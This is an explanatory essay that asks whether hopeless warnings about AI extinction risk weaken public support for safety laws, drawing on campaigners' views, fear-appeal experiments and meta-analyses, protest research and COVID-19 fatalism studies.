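# Does Hopelessness About AI Risk Reduce Public Support for Safety Policy?

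## The claim that hopelessness weakens support for AI policy

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that advanced AI systems wipe out humanity or permanently take control of its future. Some AI researchers and campaigners think this risk is high and have spent years trying to warn the public. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a short statement on the risk of extinction that drew press coverage around the world. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By the spring of 2026 AI safety groups were signing up online video makers to spread the warning, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The measures these people want range from mandatory annual safety reports from AI companies to an international treaty that would halt work on the most powerful systems.

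Some people who work on AI risk fear that the strongest warnings could make safety laws less likely to pass. Many people who come to believe that AI will probably kill everyone might also conclude that nothing can stop it, and then lose interest in laws meant to prevent it.

### The causal chain

The claim is a causal chain with three links. First, a doom message, which presents catastrophe as likely and offers little or no way out, raises perceived risk, meaning how likely and how severe a person thinks the danger is. Second, higher perceived risk leads to hopelessness, the belief that nothing people do can prevent the catastrophe (many studies call this fatalism). Third, hopelessness lowers policy support, meaning whether people say they favour a law, or political engagement, meaning what they do for it, such as voting on it, donating, protesting or writing to a representative.

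Each link can fail while the others hold. The message may not change perceived risk, because people dismiss it or were already frightened. People may believe everything the message says about the danger and still think a treaty would work. Or they may despair and still tell pollsters that they favour regulation, because the question takes five seconds to answer and they also dislike AI for other reasons.

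Even if warnings about AI make some people despair, and despair makes them less likely to support a safety law, the warnings can still increase support overall. Suppose a warning leads 20 people in a hundred to take the danger seriously for the first time, and five of those 20 despair. The law gains up to 15 new supporters and loses at most five. For the warning to reduce support overall, the people it drives to despair would have to outnumber the people it wins over, which is a much stronger claim than that some people despair.

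### Pessimism and hopelessness

The second link causes the most confusion because pessimism and hopelessness seem similar. Pessimists expect things to go badly, but they can still firmly believe that action would help. For example, a smoker who expects to die of lung cancer if he carries on has a reason to quit.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Soares heads as president, shows that an organisation can think the danger is extreme without being hopeless. It holds that if anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, with anything like current methods, everyone will die. Yet in a fundraising appeal for six million dollars, MIRI (2025) wrote that "the default outcome is lethal, but the situation is not hopeless", since nobody has built such a system and governments can still prevent it.

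Tristan Harris (2025) made the same distinction in his TED talk *The Narrow Path*. Harris co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, an American nonprofit that campaigned about social media before it turned to AI. He said that believing the current race to build AI is "inevitable" is "a self-fulfilling prophecy that breeds fatalism", whereas believing that changing course is "difficult" leaves room to try.

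Pollsters cannot identify people who have lost hope by asking only how likely AI is to destroy humanity. Someone who answers "60%" may spend her weekends collecting signatures or may have given up. Pollsters can tell which only by also asking whether she thinks anything would help.

### Who holds the claim and who rejects it

The people who talk most openly about hopelessness mostly keep warning about AI. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), Harris listed risks from mass unemployment to rogue AI and then remarked that "people feel overwhelmed and then they shut down". He proposed facing the danger and asking what to steer towards instead. As he had said in the TED talk, "clarity generates agency". PauseAI, a campaign group that wants governments to pause the development of the most powerful systems, discusses hopelessness in *The difficult psychology of existential risk*. It compares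 the moment when the danger sinks in to a cancer diagnosis: "The problem is too big to tackle, and you are too small." The group still warns of extinction, but it also lists things people can do, such as writing a letter or going to a protest.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, also makes a version of the claim. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he calls the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". He wants people to take the risks seriously and describes the essay as an attempt to jolt them awake. But his main complaint about what he calls doomerism is that sensational language and extreme demands in 2023 and 2024 provoked a backlash and polarised the issue. That complaint is mostly about people dismissing the warnings, rather than believing them and giving up.

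The campaigners who go furthest, advising against leading with extinction at all, don't base their argument on hopelessness either. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote *From Catastrophic to Concrete* for three organisations that want stronger AI rules: the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They argue that "people simply don't react well" to hearing about existential risk because reminders of death make people defensive, most people underestimate exponential growth and so find scenarios of rapidly improving AI unreal, and a machine takeover resembles nothing in anyone's own life. They recommend talking about jobs and children instead, the themes that did best in their survey of 1,063 Americans on which messages would move people to act.

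If Trippenbach and colleagues are right, doom messages don't make people hopeless when they push the thought of extinction away. They also concede that they inferred these mechanisms from research in other fields and have no direct experimental evidence that the mechanisms operate for AI. Their paper is therefore a serious argument against doom messages, but it gives the hopelessness claim almost no support. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay that a technology entrepreneur posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, adopts their three reasons and concludes that extinction is the "wrong frame for building the public pressure" that moves politicians. The essay also credits the campaign group ControlAI with using extinction risk to win over more than a hundred British parliamentarians, so its advice concerns the general public and not every audience.

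In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI rejects advice to sound more diplomatic, arguing that "nothing but the full unvarnished message will motivate the action". MIRI argues that drastic measures need a drastic reason and that audiences notice when a speaker is managing them. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares gives the example of SB 1047, a California bill that would, roughly, have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, and the governor vetoed it. A friend of Soares who had helped draft it thought that a slightly milder bill might have become law. Soares thought the mildness was the problem. He found it "fishy" that people who really believed everyone might die would ask for annual reports, and he supposed that politicians did too.

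Soares acknowledges that the episode fits both readings. His better evidence comes from the book, which is as blunt as anything MIRI has published. He and Yudkowsky asked seven national security professionals to endorse it, and five gave strong praise. This is evidence against the idea that blunt talk repels everyone in Washington. But Soares offers no data on whether ordinary people who hear the same message feel that anything can be done.

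The two camps also overlap more than their slogans suggest, and much of their disagreement is about which risks to raise first. By June 2026 MIRI was running a daily news channel that covers extinction as well as nearer concerns such as jobs and privacy. MIRI hopes that readers new to the subject will then engage with the long-term risks (*Announcing*, 2026). Trippenbach and colleagues want to begin with chatbots that harm children and work towards safety testing and independent audits, which would also help against catastrophic risks.

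### When a warning backfires

A simple calculation shows how strong despair would have to be to weaken support. A policy's value to a person is roughly *p* × *e*, where *p* is the danger she sees without the policy and *e* is the share of that danger she thinks it would remove. Psychologists call *e* response efficacy, and it is a central concept in research on fear appeals, which are messages that try to persuade people by stressing a danger.

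Suppose that, before hearing a warning, someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and thinks a certain law would cut it by half, or 5 percentage points.

| | Danger without the law (*p*) | Share the law removes (*e*) | Worth of the law (*p* × *e*) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the warning | 10% | 50% | 5 points |
| Warning raises *p* only | 40% | 50% | 20 points |
| Warning raises *p* and cuts *e* | 40% | 10% | 4 points |

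If the warning changes only her view of the danger, the law becomes four times as valuable to her. If it also convinces her that laws are nearly useless, the law ends up worth slightly less than before. The warning backfires only if it lowers *e*, her faith in the law, from 50% to below 12.5%, the point where 40% × *e* equals the original 5 points. Even if her faith fell by half, to 25%, the law would be worth 10 points, twice its original value.

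A warning backfires when it lowers *e* by a larger factor than it raises *p*. If someone's *p* rises from 40% to 50%, their perceived risk has grown by only a quarter, so a drop in *e* from 50% to anything under 40% outweighs the gain. Repeating the warning to people who already believe it is therefore more likely to backfire than giving it to people who have never thought about the danger. The possible gain is also limited because *p* cannot exceed 100%, while *e* can fall to zero, at which point the size of the danger no longer matters.

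The formula leaves out any costs a law may have and any benefits unrelated to extinction, and people don't multiply probabilities before answering a pollster. It also treats "the law" as one thing, though a doom message may lower *e* for one measure and leave it high for another. Someone persuaded by MIRI may decide that annual safety reports are pointless and that only a worldwide halt would work. She could look like a fatalist on a survey question about reporting rules but would be among the strongest supporters of a treaty.

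### Why action should fall before support does

Telling a pollster that one favours a law takes almost no effort, so a respondent who thinks the law would achieve very little can still say yes. The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that most Americans already favour government rules for AI. Writing to a representative takes half an hour, and a march takes a day. Suppose the woman in the example would give up a Saturday only for a law worth at least 10 points to her. She would march if the law were worth 20 points and stay at home if it were worth 4, but she would give the pollster the same answer in both cases.

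Action also depends on beliefs that polls of policy support barely measure. These include self-efficacy, the belief that one can take the recommended step oneself, and collective efficacy, the belief that people acting together can bring about the change they want. A person may be sure that a treaty would work if governments signed it but equally sure that they never will, and so see no point in marching. This is probably the most common form of hopelessness in politics, and asking whether she supports the treaty would not reveal it.

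If hopelessness does harm, the harm should appear first in engagement, and later or never in stated support. Steady support in polls therefore can't refute the claim, and low engagement can't prove it because it could also result from low salience, meaning that people consider other issues more important. Trippenbach and colleagues report that the public broadly favours strong AI regulation but ranks AI low among its problems. Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, calls the difference between concern and participation a "mobilization gap" in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a Manifund funding proposal. Such a gap would exist even if everyone were hopeful but occupied with other things.

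### Three kinds of evidence

A survey taken at a single point in time can show that hopeless people support a law less than others do, but not why. Hopelessness may have lowered their support, or people who never cared for politics may find it convenient to believe that nothing can be done.

A survey experiment deals with this by randomly assigning people to read different messages, or none, and comparing their answers. A difference larger than chance would produce can then be attributed to the message. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, by an Oxford master's student, used this method to compare emotional appeals among 1,200 Americans. The method's weakness is that people read a few paragraphs once, on a screen, and mostly report opinions or intentions. Some researchers therefore also measure what people do. In an experiment on AI and jobs with 11,418 people in the United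 States, Germany and Italy, Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) measured signatures on Change.org petitions as well as demand for government intervention.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people who attended a talk at Harvard on the Yudkowsky and Soares book. After the talk, their median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe if development continues unimpeded was 70%. The attendees had chosen to come, and no comparison group heard a different talk, so comparing their answers before and after is weaker evidence of the talk's effect than it looks.

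Records of behaviour count what people did, such as voting, writing letters, donating or attending protests. Their great strength is that these acts take time, effort or money. But people rarely receive warnings at random, and the counts don't include motives. *The AI Doc*, a 2026 documentary about AI, sold around 80,000 cinema tickets in its first ten days, according to MIRI. That figure doesn't show how many ticket buyers went home ready to write to Congress and how many went home thinking it was too late.

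## How fear appeals work, and what health experiments found

Psychologists have studied frightening messages since the early 1950s, mostly hoping to improve people's health. They have tried to frighten participants about tooth decay, tetanus, lung cancer and HIV, then measured who brushed, got the injection, stopped smoking or planned to use condoms. Many of these experiments varied both how severe the danger seemed and how effective the remedy seemed, so the results are relevant to messages that present AI risk as hopeless.

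The communication researcher Kim Witte set out the extended parallel process model in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992). Worthington calls it "the most frequently used fear appeal theory today" in the textbook chapter *Fear Appeals*.

### How a frightened person decides

Witte drew on two earlier theories. The psychologist Ronald Rogers published protection motivation theory in 1975. He argued that people protect themselves if they think a danger is severe, think it is likely to strike them and think the recommended response would prevent it. He multiplied these beliefs together, as in the *p* × *e* example. In 1983 he dropped the strict multiplication and added self-efficacy and the drawbacks of acting. Howard Leventhal had distinguished danger control, in which frightened people deal with the threat, from fear control, in which they deal only with their fear, in 1970.

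In Witte's model, people who read a warning make two judgements. They first judge the threat, which combines severity (how bad the harm would be) with susceptibility (how likely it is to happen to them). If the danger looks trivial or remote, they feel no fear and do nothing. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) quotes a breast cancer message that emphasizes susceptibility by stating that one woman in fourteen gets the disease, then reminding the reader that she runs that risk too.

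A person who is frightened by the danger then judges efficacy. A smoker might ask whether quitting would still help after thirty years (response efficacy) and whether he could get through the first week (self-efficacy). If he is confident on both counts, he moves into danger control and tries to quit. If he isn't, he tries to reduce his fear instead, and may avoid the subject, find fault with the warning or persuade himself that he is not at risk. *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* (2019) gives the example of drivers who convince themselves that they can text safely.

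Some smokers in an experiment by Brown and colleagues, described in *Reactions to threatening health messages* (ten Hoor, Peters and colleagues, 2012), seem to have reacted this way. One group received a booklet with pictures of a gangrenous foot and a cancerous jaw, while another received the same facts with milder pictures. The smokers who saw the gruesome pictures rated their own risk lower and thought less of the booklet. Ten Hoor's group then asked 93 students to guess how the smokers, or the drinkers in a similar experiment, had reacted. The students expected the gruesome booklets to work better. Even after learning the real results, they guessed no better about a second set of booklets a week later, so intuition is a poor guide to which warnings work.

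Unlike a hopeless smoker, a smoker in denial no longer believes that cigarettes will kill him. In Witte's model, hopelessness about the remedy comes first, and denial follows as a way of living with it. A survey would record that a smoker in denial perceives little risk, even if a warning had once frightened him. Some people who dismiss AI risk in surveys could likewise have been frightened by a doom message.

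Witte also predicted that a stronger warning produces more action only until people feel more threatened than able to cope. Past that tipping point, a stronger warning pushes them further into fear control. In the *p* × *e* example, a warning could backfire only by reducing someone's faith in the law. If Witte is right, it can also backfire when her faith doesn't change, provided that it was already low.

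### The two-by-two experiment

To test the model, researchers vary threat and efficacy separately and randomly assign each participant to one of the four combinations.

| | Remedy looks good | Remedy looks poor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Danger looks great | Most protective action | Little action, with denial or avoidance |
| Danger looks small | Little action, for lack of a reason | Little action |

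Threat should have more effect when efficacy is high. Researchers differ about what happens when threat is high and efficacy is low. Under what Tannenbaum and colleagues call the weak hypothesis, people frightened by a message that offers no good remedy act about as much as people who were never frightened, or somewhat more. Under the strong hypothesis they act less, so the warning backfires.

Smerecnik and Ruiter (2010) ran such an experiment on HIV. Some participants read that condoms prevent infection, and others read that infection is possible even with a condom. Within each group, they compared a more threatening text with a less threatening one and measured how strongly people intended to use condoms. The more threatening text raised intentions by 0.76 among those who had read that condoms work and lowered them by 0.19 among the others.

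These figures are values of *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. When *d* is 0.3, the average member of the higher-scoring group scores above about 62% of the other group.

The 0.19 drop fits the strong hypothesis, but only 30 people took part at each level of efficacy, so chance could easily have produced it. The other large backfires also come from small experiments. Smalec and Klingle (2000) tried to persuade people with bulimia to seek help. They found a *d* of −0.60 for threat when they described seeking help as difficult and 1.40 when they described it as easy, with 22 people in each comparison. Two much larger experiments found no harm. Wong and Cappella (2009) compared weak and strong threats and found a *d* of −0.01 among 277 smokers who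 read little about how to quit, against 0.81 among 278 who read more. In Taiwan, Chu (1966) found that fear helped a little (0.36) even when the remedy looked poor, and much more (1.71) when it looked good.

Because the researchers set threat and efficacy independently, the experiments can't show whether a greater threat *causes* people to lose faith in the remedy, which matters for AI. This step from perceived risk to hopelessness is the second link in the causal chain, and economists tested it during the COVID-19 pandemic. The two-by-two experiments test what happens afterwards, when people already doubt the remedy.

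### What the pooled experiments found

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, have found that frightening messages work on average. Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 248 samples with 27,372 participants and found that people who received the more frightening message moved further towards its recommendation, with an effect size (*d*) of 0.29. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, counted only intentions and behaviour, not attitudes, and found an effect of 0.31 across 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants. They started from the earlier team's list of studies and kept about half, so their result is only a partial check on the first.

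The reviewers also agree that the remedy matters. Witte and Allen (2000), in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, found that strong fear combined with a convincing remedy changed behaviour most, while strong fear with a weak remedy produced the most defensive reactions. In Tannenbaum's data, fear appeals that included a statement about efficacy had twice the effect of those that didn't (0.43 against 0.21). Bigsby and Albarracín also examined the 19 comparisons in which researchers varied the remedy within frightening messages. Adding a convincing remedy had an effect of 0.79, far larger than the 0.31 effect of fear itself.

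| | What they pooled | Average effect (*d*) | Fear without a good remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Witte and Allen | 8 to 24 comparisons for each outcome | 0.23 to 0.35 for statements about efficacy | Most defensive reactions |
| Peters and colleagues | 6 experiments | 0.31 for threat, when efficacy is high | Negative, just short of statistical significance |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | 248 samples, 27,372 people | 0.29 for fear | 0.21 |
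| Bigsby and Albarracín | 158 comparisons, 19,736 people | 0.31 for fear | 0.18 |

The papers disagree about what fear appeals do when efficacy is low. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no condition in which fear appeals backfired and rejected the strong hypothesis. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, had concluded that threat has an effect only when efficacy is high. Ten Hoor and colleagues, a group that includes Peters, Ruiter and Kok, add that the effect of threat at low efficacy was negative and almost statistically significant. They advise against threatening messages unless the audience is already confident or the campaign can make it confident.

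The two teams reached different answers largely because they included different experiments. Peters, Ruiter and Kok included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy in a full two-by-two design and measured behaviour, and six met these criteria. One of the three defended the strict criteria on the blog Sciencer (2016), saying that earlier reviewers had not chosen studies rigorously enough. Tannenbaum's team included any experiment that compared more and less frightening messages and measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour, then sorted the messages by whether they mentioned a remedy.

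Kok, Peters and colleagues (2018), in *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence*, disputed the favourable reading of the evidence on fear appeals. They argued that a sound test compares a threatening message with a non-threatening one at both high and low efficacy, assigns people at random and measures behaviour. They found no support for fear appeals in the evidence that met this standard, and they accused other health psychologists of ignoring or misreading the science. Malouff (2018), in *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour*, summarises their case as being that nobody has shown convincingly that fear works on people who doubt their ability to change, such as smokers. A campaign might therefore persuade confident readers who need little help but fail with the addicted smokers it most needs to reach.

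In Tannenbaum's data, messages that stressed only the severity of a danger improved attitudes and intentions, but their effect on behaviour was not clearly above zero. Messages that stressed both severity and the reader's own susceptibility did change behaviour. A warning that AI could end civilisation describes a severe danger, but a listener may not feel that it concerns her own life in the next few years.

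Kok's team also have reason to distrust comparisons between messages that do and don't mention a remedy. Smokers who see a poster of a diseased lung already know that quitting would help, so leaving that out doesn't make them hopeless. But few people have a settled view of whether a treaty on AI development would work, so readers of a frightening article about AI that omits the remedy are much less likely to know of one they trust.

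Bigsby and Albarracín came closer to testing hopelessness because they separated messages that didn't mention the remedy from messages that cast doubt on it. In 17 comparisons, with 1,311 participants, people read a frightening message in which the recommended step looked ineffective, and fear still had a positive effect of 0.23. Where the step looked too difficult, the effect was 0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero. This is the best health evidence against the strong hypothesis, but there were few studies, and the doubts were usually mild. A message saying that condoms sometimes fail, for example, is much milder than one saying that nothing can save the reader. Researchers rarely raise stronger doubts because many consider it unethical to lower people's confidence in a measure that protects them.

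On balance, the evidence fits the weak hypothesis better. A warning without a remedy probably achieves about half of what it could have, but existing experiments don't show that it usually does harm. They do leave open the possibility that it harms people who already feel powerless, the group Kok's team worry about.

### Death, extreme danger and public issues

Three other findings help in judging how far the health results apply to AI.

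Tannenbaum's team tested the idea that reminders of death make people defensive, which Trippenbach and colleagues gave as a reason for not leading with extinction. Merely mentioning death does not seem to put people off. Of the 248 samples, 89 had received messages that mentioned death, and those messages still worked, with a *d* of 0.16 when researchers measured the effect on the same day and 0.35 when they waited more than two weeks. The only messages that looked harmful combined a mention of death with advice to give up something that supports a person's self-esteem, such as tanning. Their *d* was −0.11 in 18 samples, which could easily be chance. The messages were about ordinary deaths, from cancer or car crashes, and the death of everyone may affect people differently.

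Making a message more frightening seems to stop helping beyond a moderate level of fear. In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison of high with moderate fear, the difference in effect was −0.05, and the true figure could plausibly lie between −0.34 and 0.24. A campaigner who moves from "this could be a disaster" to "this will kill your children" may therefore gain nothing, although the range is too wide to exclude a modest benefit or loss.

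Most of the evidence also concerns health rather than AI risk, including about 80% of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín studied. In their 11 comparisons on environmental and social issues, fear had an effect of only 0.06, the smallest of the ten topics they examined. Tannenbaum's team found 0.24 for a similar category, with a wide margin of error. Neither figure is evidence that warnings about public dangers backfire, but if the smaller one is right, they may achieve very little.

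### When the remedy is a law

A smoker who quits benefits whatever other people do, but a voter who supports an AI safety law benefits only if a legislature passes it and companies obey. A treaty also requires rival governments to sign and comply. Efficacy for AI policy therefore includes confidence that other people will act.

Health psychologists can't yet say which kind of efficacy matters most, even for private acts. *Sixty years of fear appeal research* (Ruiter, Kessels and colleagues, 2014) treats self-efficacy as the most important kind. Bigsby and Albarracín instead found that assuring people that the remedy works strengthened fear appeals, while assuring them that they could carry it out made no clear difference. They found only one study in their collection, by Wurtele and Maddux (1987), that varied self-efficacy information on its own. In that study of women and exercise, the threat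 had its largest effect (1.42) on participants who received neither assurance, which neither view predicts.

If the remedy's effectiveness matters most, campaigners for a law should explain how it would prevent a catastrophe. Self-efficacy should matter little for answering a poll but more for joining a campaign. Tannenbaum's team found that fear appeals worked about twice as well for one-time actions as for actions people must repeat (effect sizes of 0.43 and 0.21). This suggests that fear would be better at getting people to sign a petition than at keeping them organising for a year.

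Health researchers mostly leave out collective efficacy, a group's belief in its own abilities. In *Self-Efficacy* (1997), the psychologist Albert Bandura treated this belief as more than the sum of the members' confidence in themselves. For example, footballers may each be sure of their own skill but have no faith in the team.

People may also believe that a group can succeed and still not take part. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained that people enjoy a public benefit whether or not they helped bring it about, and that in a large group one person's effort hardly changes the outcome. A safety law protects people who never signed a petition for it. This gives even hopeful people a reason not to act, besides the low salience of AI.

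Research on protest helps explain why some people turn up anyway. In *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action* (2008), Martijn van Zomeren, Tom Postmes and Russell Spears pooled 182 results on what predicts whether people will act for their group's cause. They counted support for a protest and intentions to join as well as actual participation. Action had a correlation of 0.34 with belief that the group could succeed, 0.35 with a sense of injustice and 0.38 with identification with the group, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Feelings such as anger predicted action better than the judgement that something was unfair.

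In their model, people who identify with a group are angrier when someone wrongs it and more confident that it can win, and identification also directly motivates them to act. Identification, anger and confidence each had a separate effect after the researchers controlled for the other two. Someone who thinks the cause is lost may therefore still march because she is furious with AI companies, or because her friends are marching and she would be ashamed to stay away, whereas in Rogers's original multiplication a worthless remedy reduces motivation to zero.

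The model therefore predicts that despair will drive away a campaign's casual sympathisers before its committed members. People who have just heard a warning usually belong to no movement, and they may feel no anger, since fearing a machine is different from having a grievance against someone. Believing that action can succeed may be their main reason to act. However, the model comes from research on groups with a clear grievance, such as students facing higher fees, and it may not apply to a group as broad as "everyone alive".

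Losing hope in ordinary politics can also lead to more drastic action. Bandura argued in 1982 that when institutions ignore people, those who doubt their own abilities tend to give up, while those who are confident are more likely to protest and try to change the institutions. Nicole Tausch and colleagues tested the link between low hope and radicalism in *Explaining Radical Group Behavior* (2011) by surveying 332 German students about tuition fees, 156 Indian Muslims about their group's disadvantages and 466 British Muslims about British foreign policy.

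Respondents who believed that their group could achieve its aims were more inclined towards ordinary protest, such as demonstrations, and less inclined towards extreme acts, including violence, than those who doubted it. Anger was associated mainly with ordinary protest, and contempt for opponents with extreme acts. One explanation is that people who expect peaceful methods to fail have little to lose by breaking the rules, even if they forfeit the public sympathy that peaceful campaigners try to protect.

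These were surveys, so they can't show that low hope caused the radicalism, and approving of an extreme act is much easier than committing one. But they undermine the assumption that hopeless people always withdraw. Someone convinced that no parliament will restrain AI companies might stop writing to her representative and start blocking the entrance to a data centre, and a researcher who counted only letters would wrongly conclude that she had given up.

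## Pandemic studies of fatalism and protective behaviour

The health experiments left open whether a greater danger itself makes people lose faith in the remedy. *Fatalism, Beliefs, and Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Akesson, Ashworth-Hayes and colleagues, 2020) came closer to testing this. In the last week of March 2020, the economists changed how infectious people thought the coronavirus was, then asked how willing they were to take precautions. People who thought it more infectious were slightly less willing, which the economists called the "fatalism effect".

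### The fatalism effect

The team recruited 3,610 people online, 1,859 in the United States and 1,751 in the United Kingdom, and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group read on a poster that a carrier infects two other people on average. Another read the same poster with "five" in place of "two". The third saw no poster. Both numbers were within the range of expert estimates at the time, which ran from one to six.

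Most participants believed the numbers were much higher. Their average guess was that one carrier infects 28 others. They also put the chance that an infected person dies at about 11%, while American health officials estimated 1.8% to 3.4%. The posters only partly corrected the guesses about how many people a carrier infects. Afterwards, the average guess was 21 among people who had read "two", 26 among those who had read "five" and 29 among those who had seen no poster.

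The economists used the posters as an *instrument*, a source of random variation that changes a belief and should affect behaviour only through that belief. Directly comparing people who think the virus very infectious with people who don't would mislead, because they also differ in other ways, such as education. The "five" group's estimate of how many people a carrier infects was about 5.1 higher than the "two" group's, and they were 2.3 percentage points less likely to say they would avoid meeting people at high risk over the next week. Dividing 2.3 by 5.1 gives a fall in willingness of roughly half a percentage point for each extra person they thought a carrier would infect.

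| Precaution | Willing in the "two" group | Difference in the "five" group | Change per extra person infected | Could easily be chance? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avoid high-risk people, next week | 93% | −2.3 points | −0.45 | No |
| Avoid high-risk people, in two months | 94% | −2.6 points | −0.49 | No |
| Wash hands often, next week | 98% | −0.6 points | −0.11 | Yes |
| Wash hands often, in two months | 98% | −1.3 points | −0.26 | No |
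| Work from home, next week | 47% | −2.8 points | −0.53 | Yes |
| Work from home, in two months | 47% | −1.9 points | −0.37 | Yes |

All six estimates point the same way. They barely changed when the team dropped people who had answered 100, the highest number allowed, or people who had rushed through the survey. When the team reweighted the sample, three-quarters of it under 45, to match the population by age, gender and location, the differences stayed about as large, but most became too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Akesson (2020), in *Beliefs and behaviors about COVID-19*, registered the trial a month after the fieldwork ended and listed willingness to take precautions as a secondary outcome, so the registration gives these results only limited support.

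The effect seemed to be larger among people who had initially thought the virus more infectious, at least for avoiding high-risk people. For the coming week, the drop for each extra person they thought a carrier would infect was 0.2 points among those whose first guess was below about 33, 1.2 points in the middle group and 1.7 points among those above about 66. One would expect this pattern if extreme beliefs cause fatalism, but each group was too small for any of these figures to be reliable. An earlier study of HIV in Malawi by the economist Jason Kerwin found fatalism only in some subgroups and not on average.

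The result is hard to apply to warnings, mainly because both posters were good news. Even "five" was far below what most people believed. Compared with people who saw no poster, the "five" group was no less willing to take any of the precautions, while the "two" group was 3.9 points more willing to avoid high-risk people in two months' time. The economists prefer not to rely on this comparison, because seeing any poster may remind people to be careful. Still, they found that reassuring frightened people made them slightly more cautious, but they did not test whether frightening calm people would make them give up.

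### Why a greater danger can make a precaution look pointless

Akesson's team explain the effect with a small model. A woman who stays at home still has some chance *p* of catching the virus, perhaps while shopping. If she also sees friends, she has a chance *q* of catching it from them. Her total risk is *p* + *q* − *pq*, so staying in lowers her risk by *q*(1 − *p*). When she comes to think the virus is more infectious, her estimates of both *p* and *q* rise. A higher *q* makes staying in more worthwhile, but a higher *p* makes it less so, because she is more likely to catch the virus anyway. She becomes fatalistic, and has less reason to stay in, when the effect of *p* is larger than the effect of *q*.

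For example, suppose someone meets 20 people a week and could avoid only ten of them.

| Risk from each contact | Chance of infection with 20 contacts | Chance with 10 contacts | Saved by cutting 10 contacts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 18.2% | 9.6% | 8.6 points |
| 5% | 64% | 40% | 24 points |
| 6.7% | 75% | 50% | 25 points |
| 30% | 99.9% | 97.2% | 2.7 points |

Precaution is most valuable when the danger is moderate. If she raises her estimate of the risk per contact from 1% to 5%, staying in becomes nearly three times as valuable, so a warning should make her more careful. If she raises it from 5% to 30%, staying in loses most of its value. The value peaks when she thinks she has a 75% chance of infection if she changes nothing. Akesson et al. derive the same threshold for the case where *p* and *q* rise at the same rate. If *p* rises faster than *q*, fatalism can set in sooner.

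In the earlier *p* × *e* calculation, a warning backfired only if it cut confidence in the remedy by a larger factor than it raised the danger. Here a warning can do that, and lead people to give up, without any panic or denial. Between the 5% row and the 30% row, the danger grows by about half, while the share of it that caution removes falls from 37% to under 3%.

But this reasoning applies only to beliefs about how *likely* the harm is. If she learns that the virus is deadlier than she thought, each point of risk she avoids is worth more to her, and staying in becomes more attractive in every row of the table. The posters barely changed beliefs about deadliness, so the experiment gives no evidence against stressing how bad a catastrophe would be. It bears mainly on messages that call one nearly certain.

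It is also unclear whether the participants reasoned this way, because the team never asked whether they thought precautions worked. The share who felt optimistic about their own future was 5.3 points lower in the "five" group, but pessimistic people may still take precautions such as washing their hands. The registration lists a question about participants' own chance of catching the virus by the end of August. The answers would have shown how many were past the 75% mark, but the paper doesn't report them.

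The economists offer a second explanation, in which people care about stopping the epidemic rather than protecting themselves. In a standard epidemic model, if a carrier infects 26 others, reducing that number by one lowers the peak share of infected people by only half a percentage point. Someone who believed the number was 26 might reasonably think her own small contribution was pointless.

### When fear and caution rise together

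Surveys from the same period mostly found that people who worried more were more careful. *Risk Perceptions and Protective Behaviors* (Bundorf, DeMatteis and colleagues, 2021) found this, as did *COVID-19 risk perception and public compliance with preventive measures*, a household survey across the Middle East and North Africa. In the second survey, though, people became less careful once they had caught the virus.

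The largest of these studies, *Compliance without fear* (Jørgensen, Bor and Petersen, 2021), surveyed 26,508 people in eight Western democracies between March and May 2020. In every country, people who felt more threatened took more precautions. Self-efficacy was another major source of caution, and repeat surveys of some participants showed that people's behaviour changed when their confidence did. Fear made little difference among people who already felt capable. According to Aarhus University's press release about the study, *New COVID-19 Research* (2021), such people follow the guidelines whether or not they are worried.

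This result does not show that efficacy matters more than fear, though it is sometimes read that way. It also fits poorly with the extended parallel process model, which predicts that fear moves confident people most. *Protective behavior during the second wave of the COVID-19 pandemic in Denmark*, a survey study, likewise found a weaker link between feeling threatened and being careful among people who believed that precautions make a difference. One likely reason is that confident people were already doing nearly everything the authorities asked, so fear had nothing to add. Fear was associated with more caution among less confident people, who should give up if the hopelessness claim is right.

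Worry may not be the cause, since conscientious people may both worry more and wash their hands more. Two Norwegian studies suggest that the direct effect of worry is small. *Motivational factors were more important than perceived risk or optimism for compliance* (Sætrevik and Bjørkheim, 2022) found only a slight link between perceived risk and compliance among 4,083 people in the first weeks of lockdown. *Relationship between perceived risk and compliance with infection control measures* (Bjørkheim, Hystad and Sætrevik, 2026) followed a national panel through four surveys in 2020 and found that how much danger people saw in one survey didn't predict how well they complied by the next. These results count equally against the hope of frightening the public into action and the idea that fear makes people stop acting.

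*Competing Narratives in Action* (Angrisani, Samek and Serrano-Padial, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on the second link of the chain, from perceived risk to hopelessness. It tracked the same people's beliefs about whether precautions work, and found that they became more likely to believe in precautions as they perceived more risk and less likely as they perceived less. The researchers attribute this to motivated belief, the tendency to lean towards the more comfortable view. It is convenient to think masks are useless when the danger looks small, and comforting to think they help when it looks large.

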